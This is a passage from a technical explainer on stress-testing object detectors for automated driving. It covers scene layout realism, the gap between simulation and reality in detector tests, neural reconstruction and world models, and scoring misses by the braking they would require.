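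| Test | Misses by A | Misses by B |
|---|---|---|
| 980 at the kerb, 20 elsewhere | 100 | 106 |
| 500 at the kerb, 500 elsewhere | 100 | 250 |

Chance could easily produce a difference of six misses, but not one of 150. Using context is not necessarily a fault, since it can help with distant and half-hidden people, and a detector without it might do worse on ordinary streets. But improving a detector on unusual scenes need not make it worse on ordinary ones. When Zlotnikov and colleagues added images with altered contexts to the training data, the detectors improved on both the original and the altered test images. Their images were everyday photographs, so the same might not hold for driving.

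Another argument for testing unusual layouts is that they can occur both before and after accidents. After a crash, a truck may lie on its side, a van may stand across two lanes, and passengers may walk about on a motorway. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, far from any crossing, when a self-driving test car hit her. A test restricted to common layouts would leave out many of the scenes in which missing an object is most dangerous.

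But accidents also follow patterns. An overturned truck rests on the road, debris lies around it, and people tend to gather near the vehicles. A scene with randomly scattered objects looks no more like a crash than like an ordinary street. This argument therefore supports building layouts from crash reports and emergency calls, but gives little support to random placement.

The third reason is that software that learns layouts from recorded traffic tends to leave out whatever the recordings lack. *SceneGen* (Tan, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that starts with a map and the test car's position and speed, then adds one road user at a time. It samples each one's class, position, size, heading and velocity based on everything already in the scene. Training maximises the probability that the network assigns to recorded scenes, so it does little to raise the probability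 of arrangements that never occur in them.

Two further rules remove some layouts that occur in real traffic. First, for each position, heading and velocity, the software draws ten values and keeps the most likely. Suppose one real van in ten stands at an angle, a single draw matches that rate, and the network assigns any angled van a lower probability than any parallel one. The software then places an angled van only if all ten draws are angled, which happens once in 10 billion scenes. Second, the software rejects any vehicle or cyclist whose box collides with another, so crash scenes with overlapping boxes never appear.

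Tan and colleagues kept the likeliest draw with good reason, since plain sampling from such networks can produce badly malformed scenes. That choice suppresses unusual layouts, but the network can also help find them. Tan and colleagues ranked recorded scenes by negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable scenes, and found one in which a road user was breaking a traffic rule. That road user scored 21.28, compared with an average of 1.94 for vehicles. If it was a vehicle, the network gave it a probability density about e^(21.28 − 1.94), or 250 million, times lower than a vehicle with the average score. Such a ranking can only find rare layouts that cars have already recorded, so engineers still need a person or a program to propose others.

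### What placement does in training

The best-known evidence for realistic placement comes from an experiment at NVIDIA. In *Structured Domain Randomization*, Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018) trained a detector on rendered images alone and tested it on 7,500 real images from KITTI. They compared two training sets of 25,000 images each. The first used unstructured randomisation, which scatters cars and other objects over unrelated background photographs. The second used structured randomisation, in which software picks one of about 20 kinds of road, then its curvature, lighting and number of lanes, and finally puts cars in the lanes and pedestrians on the pavements.

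| Cars in the KITTI test | AP, unstructured | AP, structured |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 56.7 | 77.3 |
| Moderate | 38.8 | 65.6 |
| Hard | 24.0 | 52.2 |

The advantage of structure grew from 21 points to 28 as the moderate and hard levels added smaller and more hidden cars. This fits the idea that such cars are difficult to recognise without context. Adding more unstructured images did not make up for the difference. On a smaller set of real images, 1,000 structured images gave an AP of 43.7 at the hard level, while 100,000 unstructured ones gave 25.6.

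The structured and unstructured images differed in texture as well as layout. The unstructured images had random photographs as textures on the cars, while the structured ones had ordinary paint and asphalt. The most faithful layouts also did not give the best result. With 21,000 images from Virtual KITTI, which reproduces five real KITTI videos, the detector reached only 39.9 at the hard level, which Prakash and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

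Tan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They generated 250,000 layouts with each of six methods, turned them all into LiDAR data with the same simulator, trained a detector on each set and tested it on real LiDAR scans. SceneGen's layouts gave an AP of 82.4 for vehicles, and the other methods gave 63.0 to 76.3. Real layouts run through the same simulator gave 86.7. The gap between SceneGen and real layouts was wider for pedestrians, at 48.7 versus 61.6.

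A 2025 study from the research group of another chip maker, Qualcomm, separates realistic layouts from merely recorded ones. Petersen, Abati and colleagues (2025), in *Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection*, used an image generator to add objects to real street photographs. For a realistic new position, their software:

1. draws a class, with rare classes as likely as common ones;
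2. draws a distance that is typical for that class;
3. picks a point on the road, pavement or verge at about that distance;
4. draws a height to suit the distance and a width to suit the height.

They compared this with using random positions and with replacing existing objects in place. The table gives the gain in mean average precision (mAP) over training on real photographs alone. Its first two columns are for nuImages, a set of street photographs related to nuScenes.

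| Position of the generated objects | nuImages, low resolution | nuImages, full resolution | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic and new | +1.4 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| Random | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Original | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Realistic new positions worked best in every experiment. Original positions beat random ones at low resolution but did worse than random ones at full resolution and on BDD100K. Resolution may not be the reason, because the low-resolution detectors trained for 12 passes through the data and the others for 36. Replacing existing objects is also inherently limited, because it cannot add many trailers to streets that have none.

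The advantage of realistic positions came only partly from position itself. At full resolution, the detector reached an mAP of 52.0 with realistic positions and sizes, 51.6 when only the positions or only the sizes were realistic, and 51.3 when both were random. When Petersen and colleagues pasted objects in without adapting them to the scene, realistic positions and sizes added only 0.1 to 0.2 points. A generator that draws an object to fit its surroundings probably draws it better in a sensible place, so some of the benefit may come from better images.

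Rare vehicles gained the most. AP for trailers, which made up 0.6 per cent of the real objects, rose from 21.7 to 25.3 at full resolution with realistic positions. Placement made almost no difference for pedestrians, who made up about a quarter of the real objects. Their AP was 49.7 without generated objects and between 49.6 and 49.8 with them. The experiment therefore provides little guidance on where to put pedestrians, even in training.

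All three studies varied the training layouts and tested on real recordings. Their results support the view that detectors learn from layouts, so a detector's score will probably change if the test layouts differ from those in its training data. The studies do not show that a test with realistic layouts predicts performance on the road better than one with unusual layouts, because none of them varied the test layouts. Test images are also useful for a different reason than training images, since they are meant to reveal or help measure misses rather than improve the detector on typical traffic. For example, training on an image of a van standing sideways across a crossing might not raise a detector's average precision, but testing on it might expose a serious fault.

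Researchers could test directly whether layouts should follow real traffic. They could rank ten detectors by their misses in built scenes with realistic layouts, rank them again with unusual layouts, and compare both rankings with the detectors' misses on recorded rare cases.

### Measuring how realistic layouts are

A likelihood such as SceneGen's rates one scene at a time. To compare whole collections, Tan and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is small if the scenes in two collections resemble one another as much as they resemble scenes in their own collection. If x and x′ are random scenes from real traffic, y and y′ are random scenes from the test, and k measures the similarity of two scenes, then

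MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is the average. For example, let k be 1 if two vans are both parallel or both angled and 0 otherwise. On the road, 90 per cent are parallel, so two real vans match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In a test with equal numbers of each, two vans match half of the time, and so do a real van and a test van. MMD² is then 0.82 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.32, and MMD is 0.57. If the test had the road's proportions, MMD would be zero.

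The result depends on what k compares. The next table gives Tan and colleagues' figures for three comparisons, then the vehicle AP of the detector trained on each method's layouts. "Whole scene" means features from a network that predicts traffic movements.

| Method | MMD, whole scene | MMD, object sizes | MMD, headings | Vehicle AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written grammar | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 66.6 |
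| MetaSim | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 63.3 |
| Rules for following lanes | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 63.0 |
| Learned lane graph | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 71.7 |
| LayoutVAE | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 76.3 |
| SceneGen | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 82.4 |

MetaSim came close to SceneGen on whole scenes but led to a much worse detector, perhaps because its object sizes were wrong. The lane-following rules produced the most realistic headings but the lowest AP. A team that reports a single realism score could therefore choose one that makes its layouts look good. A stress test deliberately contains more rare scenes than real traffic does, so a low MMD is not its aim. It is more useful to compute MMD separately within each kind of scene, for instance to check whether the angled vans in the test stand at the same angles as real ones.

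Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi measured the realism of whole scenarios in *Synthetic vs. Real* by comparing 1,049 simulated collisions from the DeepScenario dataset with 282 real collisions of self-driving cars in California. It rained in 49 per cent of the simulated collisions and 5 per cent of the real ones. The car hit a pedestrian in 10 per cent of the simulated collisions, but in only one of the real ones (0.4 per cent). Rain was overrepresented because the simulation had only two kinds of weather and used them about equally.

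They also measured the distance from each simulated collision to the real ones, and by this measure most looked similar to real collisions. The two results are compatible because comparing frequencies shows whether scenarios occur in the test in the same proportions as on the road, while the distance shows whether a given scenario resembles something that has happened.

Both measures used only five attributes: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. They do not include the positions of objects, so a simulated crash could match a real one on all five and still have a very different layout. The real collisions are also an imperfect standard, because they reflect when and where companies chose to test. San Francisco had rain on about 19 per cent of days in 2023, far more than the share of collisions in rain, possibly because companies drove less in wet weather.

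### Finding hard scenes within ordinary layouts

Engineers can sometimes get difficult scenes from ordinary traffic. In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) used the Scenic language to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, with two ordinary traffic arrangements at a simulated junction where buildings block the view. In 25 runs, another vehicle started from anywhere on a side road after a random delay. In 25 more, it started from a band near the junction as the test car approached.

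A run counted as an edge case if the two vehicles came within 3 seconds of a collision at their current speeds, or if one crossed the other's path less than 2 seconds after the other had passed. Constrained placement produced edge cases in 20 of 25 runs and random placement in 10 of 25. If the methods were equally likely to produce edge cases, a difference this large would arise in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments. Constrained placement also reduced the average computing time per edge case from 260 to 110 seconds.

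The constrained runs differed in more than placement. The other vehicle was faster, averaging 11.5 metres per second compared with 7.5, and its release was timed to meet the test car. The additional edge cases were also less varied. All 20 involved a short gap between the two vehicles at the crossing point, while the ten from random placement included four of that kind, four with a short time to collision and two with both.

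More importantly for a detector test, Ito and Azumi measured conflicts between vehicles, not missed objects. A car can detect another vehicle perfectly and still cross its path with a second to spare. In a further experiment that came closer to testing perception, a vehicle ran a red light from behind an obstruction. The test car collided with it in 39 of 50 runs when relying on its own sensors, and in 20 of 50 when roadside equipment also supplied the positions of hidden vehicles. The difference suggests that concealment contributed to many of the collisions, but the car's detector could hardly have found a vehicle hidden from its sensors.

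### Four grades of layout

The choice between real and unusual layouts is easier with more than two categories. Nachmias, Fried and Shamir (2022), in *Prediction of Scene Plausibility*, make a useful distinction for images of rooms. A desk that floats in the air or passes through another object is impossible, while a dinner plate on the floor or a computer screen facing the wall is possible but improbable. For test scenes, it helps to divide the possible layouts further, by what recordings show:

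- A frequent layout occurs often enough for recordings to supply a usable sample.
- A rare but recorded layout occurs in the recordings, but only a few times.
- A possible but unrecorded layout breaks no physical law, but no recording contains it.
- An impossible layout could not exist on any road.

The next table applies these grades to five versions of the running example, assuming a fleet of 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day. If each car meets the pedestrian behind the van once every 100 hours of driving, the fleet meets her about 3,650 times a year. Her usual layout therefore counts as frequent, even though a single car rarely meets it.

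| Version | Grade | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| The van is parallel to the kerb and hides half of the pedestrian | Frequent | Estimating the miss rate on the road and comparing software versions |
| The van has broken down at an angle, with its rear in the lane and the pedestrian half hidden beyond it | Rare but recorded | Comparing versions and completing the estimate |
| The van stands sideways across a zebra crossing and partly hides six pedestrians | Possible but unrecorded | Showing that a failure can happen |
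| A grey board with the van's outline stands at the kerb and hides half of the pedestrian | Possible but unrecorded | Finding the cause of a failure |
| The pedestrian floats half a metre above the road beside the van | Impossible | At most, finding a cause |

Testers can measure the miss rate for the broken-down van in built scenes, but the weight of that rate in the overall estimate depends on how often the layout occurs in real traffic, which will be uncertain. If the fleet recorded the layout three times in a year, the true average could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 times a year, at 95 per cent confidence.

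The sideways van and the grey board have the same grade, but a miss behind the van counts against the detector, while a miss behind only the board doesn't need fixing.

Engineers could use the floating pedestrian to check whether the detector relies on seeing feet on the ground, but a real pedestrian whose feet are hidden behind a low wall would test this better. Misses on impossible layouts should never count towards a failure rate or against a safety claim.

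A layout that never appears in the recordings can still occur often enough to matter. Suppose the recordings contain 10 million independent pedestrian encounters and none with a van sideways across a crossing. By the 3/n rule, such an encounter could still occur as often as once in about 3.3 million. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day with 100 pedestrian encounters an hour, has 3 million encounters a day and could meet the sideways van almost daily. The 3/n limit is higher for a smaller log, so a developer with a small log has more reason to test unrecorded layouts than one with a large log.

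As with the label "edge case", the grade depends on how precisely engineers describe the layout. They should choose the level of detail before they see the detector's results, for example by setting ranges for the van's angle and the pedestrian's distance from the van. Otherwise, someone could exclude a miss from the estimate by describing its layout too narrowly.

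## Checking that a simulated failure would occur on the road

When a detector misses the pedestrian behind the van in a simulator, the fault may lie in the detector or in the simulation. The reality gap is the difference between a simulated observation or outcome and its real counterpart, and it can cause two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the detector misses the pedestrian in the simulator but would find her on a real street, so engineers waste time on a fault that would not occur there. With false confidence, the detector finds her in the simulator but would miss her on the street, so engineers don't investigate the fault. Both terms appear in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), a research review.

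### Counting both errors

To measure these errors, engineers need both a simulated and a real result for the same scene. Suppose they simulate 10,000 versions of the pedestrian behind the van and the detector misses her in 500. They then pick 50 of the misses and 150 of the other scenes at random, and stage them with a real van and a real person. The table gives invented results.

| | Missed in reality | Found in reality | Total |
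|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in the simulator | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Found in the simulator | 10 | 140 | 150 |

Simulated and real results match in 170 of 200 scenes (85 per cent). The false-alarm rate is 40 per cent (20 of 50 simulated misses), and the false-confidence rate is 6.7 per cent (10 of 150 simulated finds).

Agreement alone is a poor measure. A simulator in which the detector never missed anyone would agree with reality in 160 of these 200 scenes, or 80 per cent, without revealing any failures.

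The smaller error rate can also do more harm, because it applies to more scenes. In the 10,000 scenes, about 300 of the 500 simulated misses would also occur on the road, but so would about 633 misses in the 9,500 scenes where the simulated detector found her. The real miss rate would then be 9.3 per cent instead of the simulated 5 per cent, and about two thirds of the real misses would not have appeared in the simulation.

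Engineers who stage only the scenes where the detector failed in simulation won't learn whether it would also fail on the road in scenes it passed in simulation. If 1 in 15 simulated failures also occurs in reality, they would have to stage 44 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one real miss.

The same real test can give different results when repeated. If engineers stage each scene twice and the two results agree only 90 per cent of the time, even a perfect simulator would match the real results only about 90 per cent of the time. Engineers should therefore repeat some real tests before attributing every disagreement to the simulator.

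### Rebuilding a recorded scene

In the easiest check, engineers rebuild a recorded scene in the simulator with every object in its recorded place. They then run the same detector on the real and simulated data and compare the results object by object.

Comparing average scores is not enough to show that a simulated failure would occur on the road. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 pedestrians in the recordings and 20 of the same 100 in the simulator, but only 5 pedestrians are missed in both. Recall is 80 per cent in both, yet 15 of the 20 simulated misses do not occur in the recordings, and 15 of the 20 real misses do not occur in the simulator.

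Reway and colleagues developed a method for measuring the gap between simulation and reality in camera-based detection by comparing a detector's performance on simulated and real driving footage, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues. Detection performance is a more direct measure than how similar the images look, because a slight loss of contrast on a person's coat may affect detection more than a clearly visible difference in the road surface.

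With LiDAR, some causes of disagreement are easier to find. *Synth It Like KITTI* (Marcus, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) describes several in the CARLA simulator. Its basic LiDAR stops each ray at the first surface, even a window, while real LiDAR can partly pass through glass. A simulated van may therefore hide more of a pedestrian than a real van with windows would, which could cause a false alarm. In its basic setting, the simulator also returns a point from every surface a ray hits, while a real sensor receives no signal from some of them. A pedestrian in a black coat in the same scene may then have too many points, which could cause false confidence.

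The simulator's ground truth can also be wrong. Marcus and colleagues report that CARLA gives some vehicles boxes of the wrong size, so an accurate detection could fail to match. They also shrank the corrected boxes to match how people label partly visible cars, and found such adjustments crucial for precise detection on real data. They trained a detector on simulated data and tested it on real data. A tester here does the reverse, but has to deal with the same differences.

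If the detector's results on a real recording of a van under a working lamp match its results on a simulation of the same scene, that is some reason to trust a simulation with the van half a metre farther forward. It is a much weaker reason to trust one with the lamp off, because that changes most of the image. For layouts that no car has recorded, there is no recording to compare the simulation with.

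### Asking people to find the object

People can at least judge whether a simulated image shows a recognisable pedestrian. If they can't find her either, the detector's miss is weak evidence that it would fail on the road, because the rendering may be poor or a van may hide too much of her. Even if they see her clearly, the detector might not miss her on a real road, because detectors can react to artificial textures that people ignore.

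People who know that every image contains a pedestrian may mistake any dark shape beside a van for one. A fairer test would mix simulated images with real photographs of equally hidden pedestrians and with images that contain nobody, and ask people to mark any person they see. The rendering would probably be clear enough if they found 45 of 50 real pedestrians and 44 of 50 simulated ones, but not if they found only 20 of the simulated ones.

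This check doesn't work well for LiDAR, because few people can recognise half a pedestrian in a dozen points. It also cannot show what a detector would do with a real object. *Is the Synthesized Scene in Autonomous Driving Realistic?*, a student project by Yao, rendered ordinary chairs into five road scenes from the KITTI dataset. The camera detector from the Autoware driving system missed the chair in all 60 images.

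Yao concluded that most of the scenes were not realistic enough. That is possible, but the same detector might miss a real chair in the road, which few driving datasets contain. Both explanations would remain possible even if everyone who looked at the images recognised a chair. To decide between them, somebody would have to photograph a real chair on a road and test the detector on the photograph.

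### Staging the scene for real

Staging a scene on a test track can settle whether a simulated failure would occur on the road, but it costs far more than a simulation, so engineers have to choose which scenes to stage. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues chose from scenes written in the Scenic language. They used scans and photographs to build a virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California.

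In the scenario, a self-driving car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed in front of it, stopped briefly, and walked on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before stopping, and how long she waited. Software ran many versions and sorted them into safe and unsafe ones. The researchers then picked representative cases and repeated them on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

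Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy, so the false-alarm rate was 37.5 per cent. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track, so the false-confidence rate was 6.7 per cent.

The smallest counts that give these percentages are 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15. With those counts, the 95 per cent Wilson intervals would run from 31 to 86 per cent for the share of unsafe simulated cases that were also unsafe in reality, and from 1 to 30 per cent for false confidence. The uncertainty would be greater if some results came from repeated runs of the same case. The percentages come from one manoeuvre at one site. They also measure unsafe behaviour by the whole car, which can result from errors in prediction or planning as well as from a missed pedestrian.

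Testing the detector alone can be simpler. Engineers can park the test car 20 metres from a van, have somebody stand half hidden behind it, and record what the detector reports. Because the car is parked, they can safely use a real person instead of a dummy, which may reflect light and laser pulses differently. They might test dozens of combinations of coat, lighting and concealment in one evening. They would still need moving tests to check for faults such as motion blur.

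Testers can also keep the real street and simulate only the dangerous part. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) describes a real self-driving car that receives live sensor data with virtual road users added. To measure the gap between simulation and reality, the researchers placed a real obstacle in the car's path, then replaced it with a virtual copy in the same position. They compared the images, the perception software's output and the braking, and reported a small gap, although the car's path differed slightly between runs. This is a good design because it changes only the obstacle. It shows how well the simulator inserts that particular obstacle, but a half-hidden pedestrian would need a separate comparison.

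Testing with a small model vehicle lowers the cost further. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares a small indoor vehicle carrying a camera and LiDAR with its virtual copy, and examines errors in perception, movement and driving behaviour separately. It identifies conditions in which failures in one form of testing do not occur in another. A full-sized car's sensors detect different objects at different distances, so for such a car these results are best used as suggestions of which conditions to test.

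### The in-car study with 53 recreated scenes

BMW researchers rebuilt simulated scenes in reality for a different task. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, tested software that answers questions about images of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. An automatic search had generated images on which the software gave wrong answers. The researchers picked 53 images at random from both failed and passed tests and recreated them in a real car with three participants, real objects and a baby doll, which took up to six hours.

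Three other people compared the pairs and judged, by majority vote, that every recreation showed the same scene as its simulated image. The software then answered the same questions about each image three times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer to each question. Its answers for the simulated and real images were both right or both wrong in 89 per cent of comparisons.

The 89 per cent is the rate of agreement on individual features, such as the seat belt or a suitcase, not on whole images. With 12 features and 53 pairs, there would be 636 comparisons and about 70 disagreements. If the disagreements were spread at random, about a quarter of the pairs would agree on all 12 features (0.89¹² ≈ 0.25). They were not, so the true share is probably higher.

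For road tests, the pattern of disagreement is more informative than the average. Results differed in only 2 per cent of comparisons for features of the driver, such as facial expression. Sorokin and Friedl report more trouble with luggage partly hidden behind the front seats and with a black seat belt on a black shirt, which are the closest equivalents in a car interior to a half-hidden pedestrian and a dark coat at night. A simulator can therefore have high average agreement and still be least reliable for the cases a stress test is meant to cover.

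Even so, this is weak evidence about road detectors. The software answers questions about objects a metre or two away and doesn't have to locate a person at 30 metres. The reported rate also combines agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones, so it doesn't show what share of simulated failures recurred in the real car.

### Repeating the test in a second simulator

Engineers who cannot stage a scene in the real world can repeat it in another simulator. A miss that appears in only one simulator is probably a false alarm. Suppose that, of 100 simulated misses, 60 would occur on the road and 40 would not. The second simulator reproduces 54 of the 60 real failures and 10 of the 40 false alarms. If the engineers keep only the misses that both simulators produce, the share of false alarms falls from 40 to 16 per cent, but they also discard six real failures.

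The benefit of a second simulator depends on how independent it is of the first. If both use the same faulty model of a pedestrian, the second might reproduce 36 of the 40 false alarms, and the rate would stay at 40 per cent. Different simulators can share vehicle models, a graphics engine or a formula for reflections, so engineers should check what two simulators have in common before counting them as two sources of evidence.

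Lambertenghi and colleagues review two research tools that use several simulators. Digital siblings combines the simulators' predictions, and its makers tested it against a virtual copy of a small vehicle. MultiSim searches for failures across simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept that these tools have benefits but find no proof in them that simulators that agree with each other also match reality. If engineers rerun only the misses in other simulators, they also do nothing about false confidence, where a detector succeeds in simulation but would fail on the road.

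### What 235 studies measured

The October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that researchers rarely fill in the whole two-by-two table. They searched the peer-reviewed literature since 2018, found 4,195 publications, and selected 235 studies that measure or reduce the reality gap in tests of driving systems. Of these, 179 (76 per cent) work on reducing the gap, and 76 of those also measure it. The other 56 only measure it.

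Perception is the most common single subject, with 84 studies addressing only this part of the gap between simulation and reality. A broader count of research targets puts 105 studies under perception, including 56 on cameras, 23 on LiDAR and 10 on radar, and most of the rest combine sensors. A shortage of research on simulated sensor data is therefore not the main problem.

The choice of measurements is a more serious one. The review sorts the main measurements into four families:

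- sensor data and perception, such as image similarity or average precision (107 studies)
- driving behaviour, such as speed and path (96 studies)
- vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration and steering (37 studies)
- safety outcomes, such as collisions (34 studies)

Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family. Nine of these cover at least three families, and three cover all four. This matters because a difference in an image affects a test result only if it changes the detector's output and, in a test of the whole car, how the car drives. Measuring only image similarity cannot show whether the detector would miss the same pedestrian. If a study measures only collisions, it cannot show whether a missed pedestrian caused them. Even studies that measure several families don't necessarily trace how one effect leads to the next.

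More than half of the studies (132) compare simulation and reality directly or in matched tests, but only eight report a pass/fail rate or how often a human driver had to take over. Another 21 use human or qualitative judgments. In 15 of the studies that only try to reduce the gap, the review found no substantive evaluation of whether the method worked. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired tests that report all four outcomes and separate routine scenes from those near the pass mark. Such a set would be very useful for detectors, since their perception can be compared on recorded images or LiDAR scans without driving a car through every scene again.

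The review leaves out industrial reports, so its counts may miss thousands of paired tests that a company has run but not published. The counts also show what researchers studied, not how well their methods worked. Studies that use the same simulator may share its faults, and 45 of the studies use CARLA.

### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

In the simulators described so far, artists or engineers build the roads and vehicles. Neural reconstruction replaces much of this work with recorded driving. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that learns the colour and opacity of each point in a scene from photographs taken at different positions. To draw one pixel, the software follows a ray into the scene and adds up the colours of the points along it:

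C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … , with wᵢ = αᵢ(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁).

Here cᵢ is the colour of point i and αᵢ is its opacity, from 0 for clear air to 1 for a solid surface. A van door has an opacity of 1, so nothing behind it affects the pixel. If the network wrongly gives the edge of the van an opacity of 0.5, half of the pedestrian's colour will show through. This error could matter a good deal in a test of half-hidden people. Gaussian splatting, a newer method, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs and blends them in a similar way.

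Engineers can move the camera or shift a recorded vehicle in a reconstruction, so one recording of the pedestrian behind the van can produce many related scenes. The surroundings look like the real street because they are built from a recording of it. But the software has to estimate what surfaces look like where no camera recorded them, such as the far side of the van.

Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, measured how detectors respond to such images. They reconstructed 111 scenes from nuScenes with NeuRAD, then a leading method for driving scenes. They left some of the real images out of the reconstruction, used NeuRAD to render the same views, and ran three camera detectors on both the real and rendered images.

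All three detectors did worse on the reconstructed images. BEVFormer, which combines several cameras into a view from above, declined the least. FCOS3D, which works on one camera image at a time, lost more than half of its mAP. The boxes for objects the detectors did find were less affected, so the drop came mainly from missing objects and reporting objects that weren't there. In one poor reconstruction, BEVFormer missed even nearby cars that it would be expected to find in good images. A tester who used these images without comparing them with real ones could therefore record many failures that wouldn't occur on the road.

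They also measured detection agreement, which shows whether a detector makes the same mistakes on the real and reconstructed images. They scored the detections on the reconstructed images, treating those on the real images as ground truth, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores. Agreement fell with distance, so an object missed at 40 metres in a reconstruction needs more checking than one missed at 10 metres.

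The test scenes were easier than a typical stress test. Lindström and colleagues used only daytime scenes without heavy rain, because no neural method for driving data could handle lens flare or water spray at the time. NeuRAD also treats every moving object as rigid, which works better for a van than for a walking pedestrian. The simulated views compared with real images were from camera positions between recorded ones, where reconstruction is easiest. A view from a new lane is harder to render, and there is no real image to compare it with.

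One proposal is to train the detectors to tolerate flaws in the images. After further training that included reconstructed images, mAP on such images rose by 74.1 per cent for FCOS3D and 45.5 per cent for PETR, though both did slightly worse on real images. Retraining reduces false alarms, but the test results then apply to the retrained detector. Either the car has to use that version too, or the engineers have to show that both versions miss the same real objects.

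Two measures of image quality, LPIPS and FID, correlated with the size of the gap. LPIPS compares a reconstructed image with its real counterpart using the features of a neural network, while FID compares the features of two whole collections of images. Engineers can use these measures to reject poor reconstructions before running a detector. They can't use either measure to confirm that a particular pedestrian was preserved in the reconstruction, because a pedestrian fills so little of the image.

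These results are from 2024, and newer methods may have a smaller gap, but the evidence is still limited. Of the 179 studies in the 2026 review that try to reduce the gap, only six use neural reconstruction.

### Generative world models

A world model goes further by generating the scene itself. It is trained on large amounts of recorded video or sensor data to predict what comes next, and an engineer can control the output with text, a layout or the car's movements. In principle, it could show the pedestrian behind the van in snow even if no car had recorded her there.

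NVIDIA presented its Cosmos family of world models in 2025, and Waymo announced a world model for its own simulations in 2026. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, Waymo describes its model as generating data for several sensors under an engineer's control. That description is not evidence that a detector would respond to a generated pedestrian as it would to a real one.

Generated data can contain errors even when a single image looks convincing. The pedestrian might appear in the camera image but not in the LiDAR data, and a detector that combines the two might discard her. She might also vanish for a few frames or change height as the car approaches. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. They also warn that a model that matches the recordings may stop matching reality once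 the car leaves the recorded path.

Early experience with generated images supports some of this caution. In preliminary experiments for their in-car study, Sorokin and Friedl considered using image generators and methods such as Cosmos to make their scenes look more real. They found that these methods could move the driver's arms or shift the camera, which would make the original ground truth wrong. A simpler method that changed only the style of the images kept the scene intact and raised agreement with the real car by 2.6 per cent.

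Generative models may be particularly weak on rare cases. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 studies, lists poor results on underrepresented data as a common limitation. A model trained on thousands of pedestrians on pavements but few behind vans at night may draw a pedestrian behind a van badly, or draw her in full view because that is more common in the training data.

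Developers could test this with recordings that neither the world model nor the detector has trained on. They would give the world model the recorded layout, weather and camera position, generate the scene again, and count how many pedestrians fall under each of the four outcomes. If the world model had trained on these recordings, it might reproduce them far better than it could generate a new scene, which would make false alarms and false confidence look rarer than they are. Developers would also have to repeat at least part of the comparison after retraining the detector or updating the world model, because either change can alter which pedestrians the detector misses.

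## Scoring missed objects, estimating failure rates and deciding when to stop

When engineers have good reason to think that a simulated miss would also occur on the road, they still have to decide how much it matters. Average precision is little help, because it counts all misses equally. Suppose a scene contains ten pedestrians, all close enough to be scored. Detector A misses only a man on the pavement 80 metres ahead. Detector B misses only a woman who has stepped out from behind a van into the lane 15 metres ahead. Both detectors have a recall of 90 per cent and, if their confidence scores are otherwise alike, the same average precision.

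*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that average precision also ignores the types and speeds of objects. The nuScenes range limit of 40 metres would exclude the man on the pavement, but a pedestrian at 39 metres would still count as much as one at 5.

### The braking a miss would require

One way to measure the danger of a miss is to calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the missed object. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do this for each moment at which the detector misses an object. For an object that moves at a steady speed or stands still, the required deceleration is

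a = v² / (2(R − vt)),

where v is the speed at which the car is closing in on the object, R is the distance between them and t is the car's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. They rate a deceleration below 2 metres per second squared as safe, 2 to 4 as moderate, 4 to 6 as critical and anything above 6 as imminent. The table applies the formula to a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour.

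| Missed object | Deceleration needed (m/s²) | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian standing in the lane, 15 m ahead | 8.9 | Imminent |
| The same pedestrian, 30 m ahead | 3.7 | Moderate |
| Person on the pavement, 80 m ahead | 1.3 | Safe |
| Car driving at 40 km/h, 15 m ahead | 0.3 | Safe |

If a miss lasts for several frames, its score is the highest value from any of those frames. The car covers the distance between the first two rows in about a second, so detecting the pedestrian a second late turns moderate braking into an emergency stop.

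The formula ignores lanes, so the person on the pavement gets the same score as somebody in the road at that distance. Kaul and colleagues therefore first check whether the car and the object could collide within five seconds, given limits on how sharply each can change speed or direction. This filter is very loose and kept 98 per cent of the missed objects. About 90 per cent of the missed cars with critical scores in nuScenes were not in the test car's path, typically being more than 20 metres to one side. A stricter filter, which predicts a single path for each vehicle, kept only 2 per cent.

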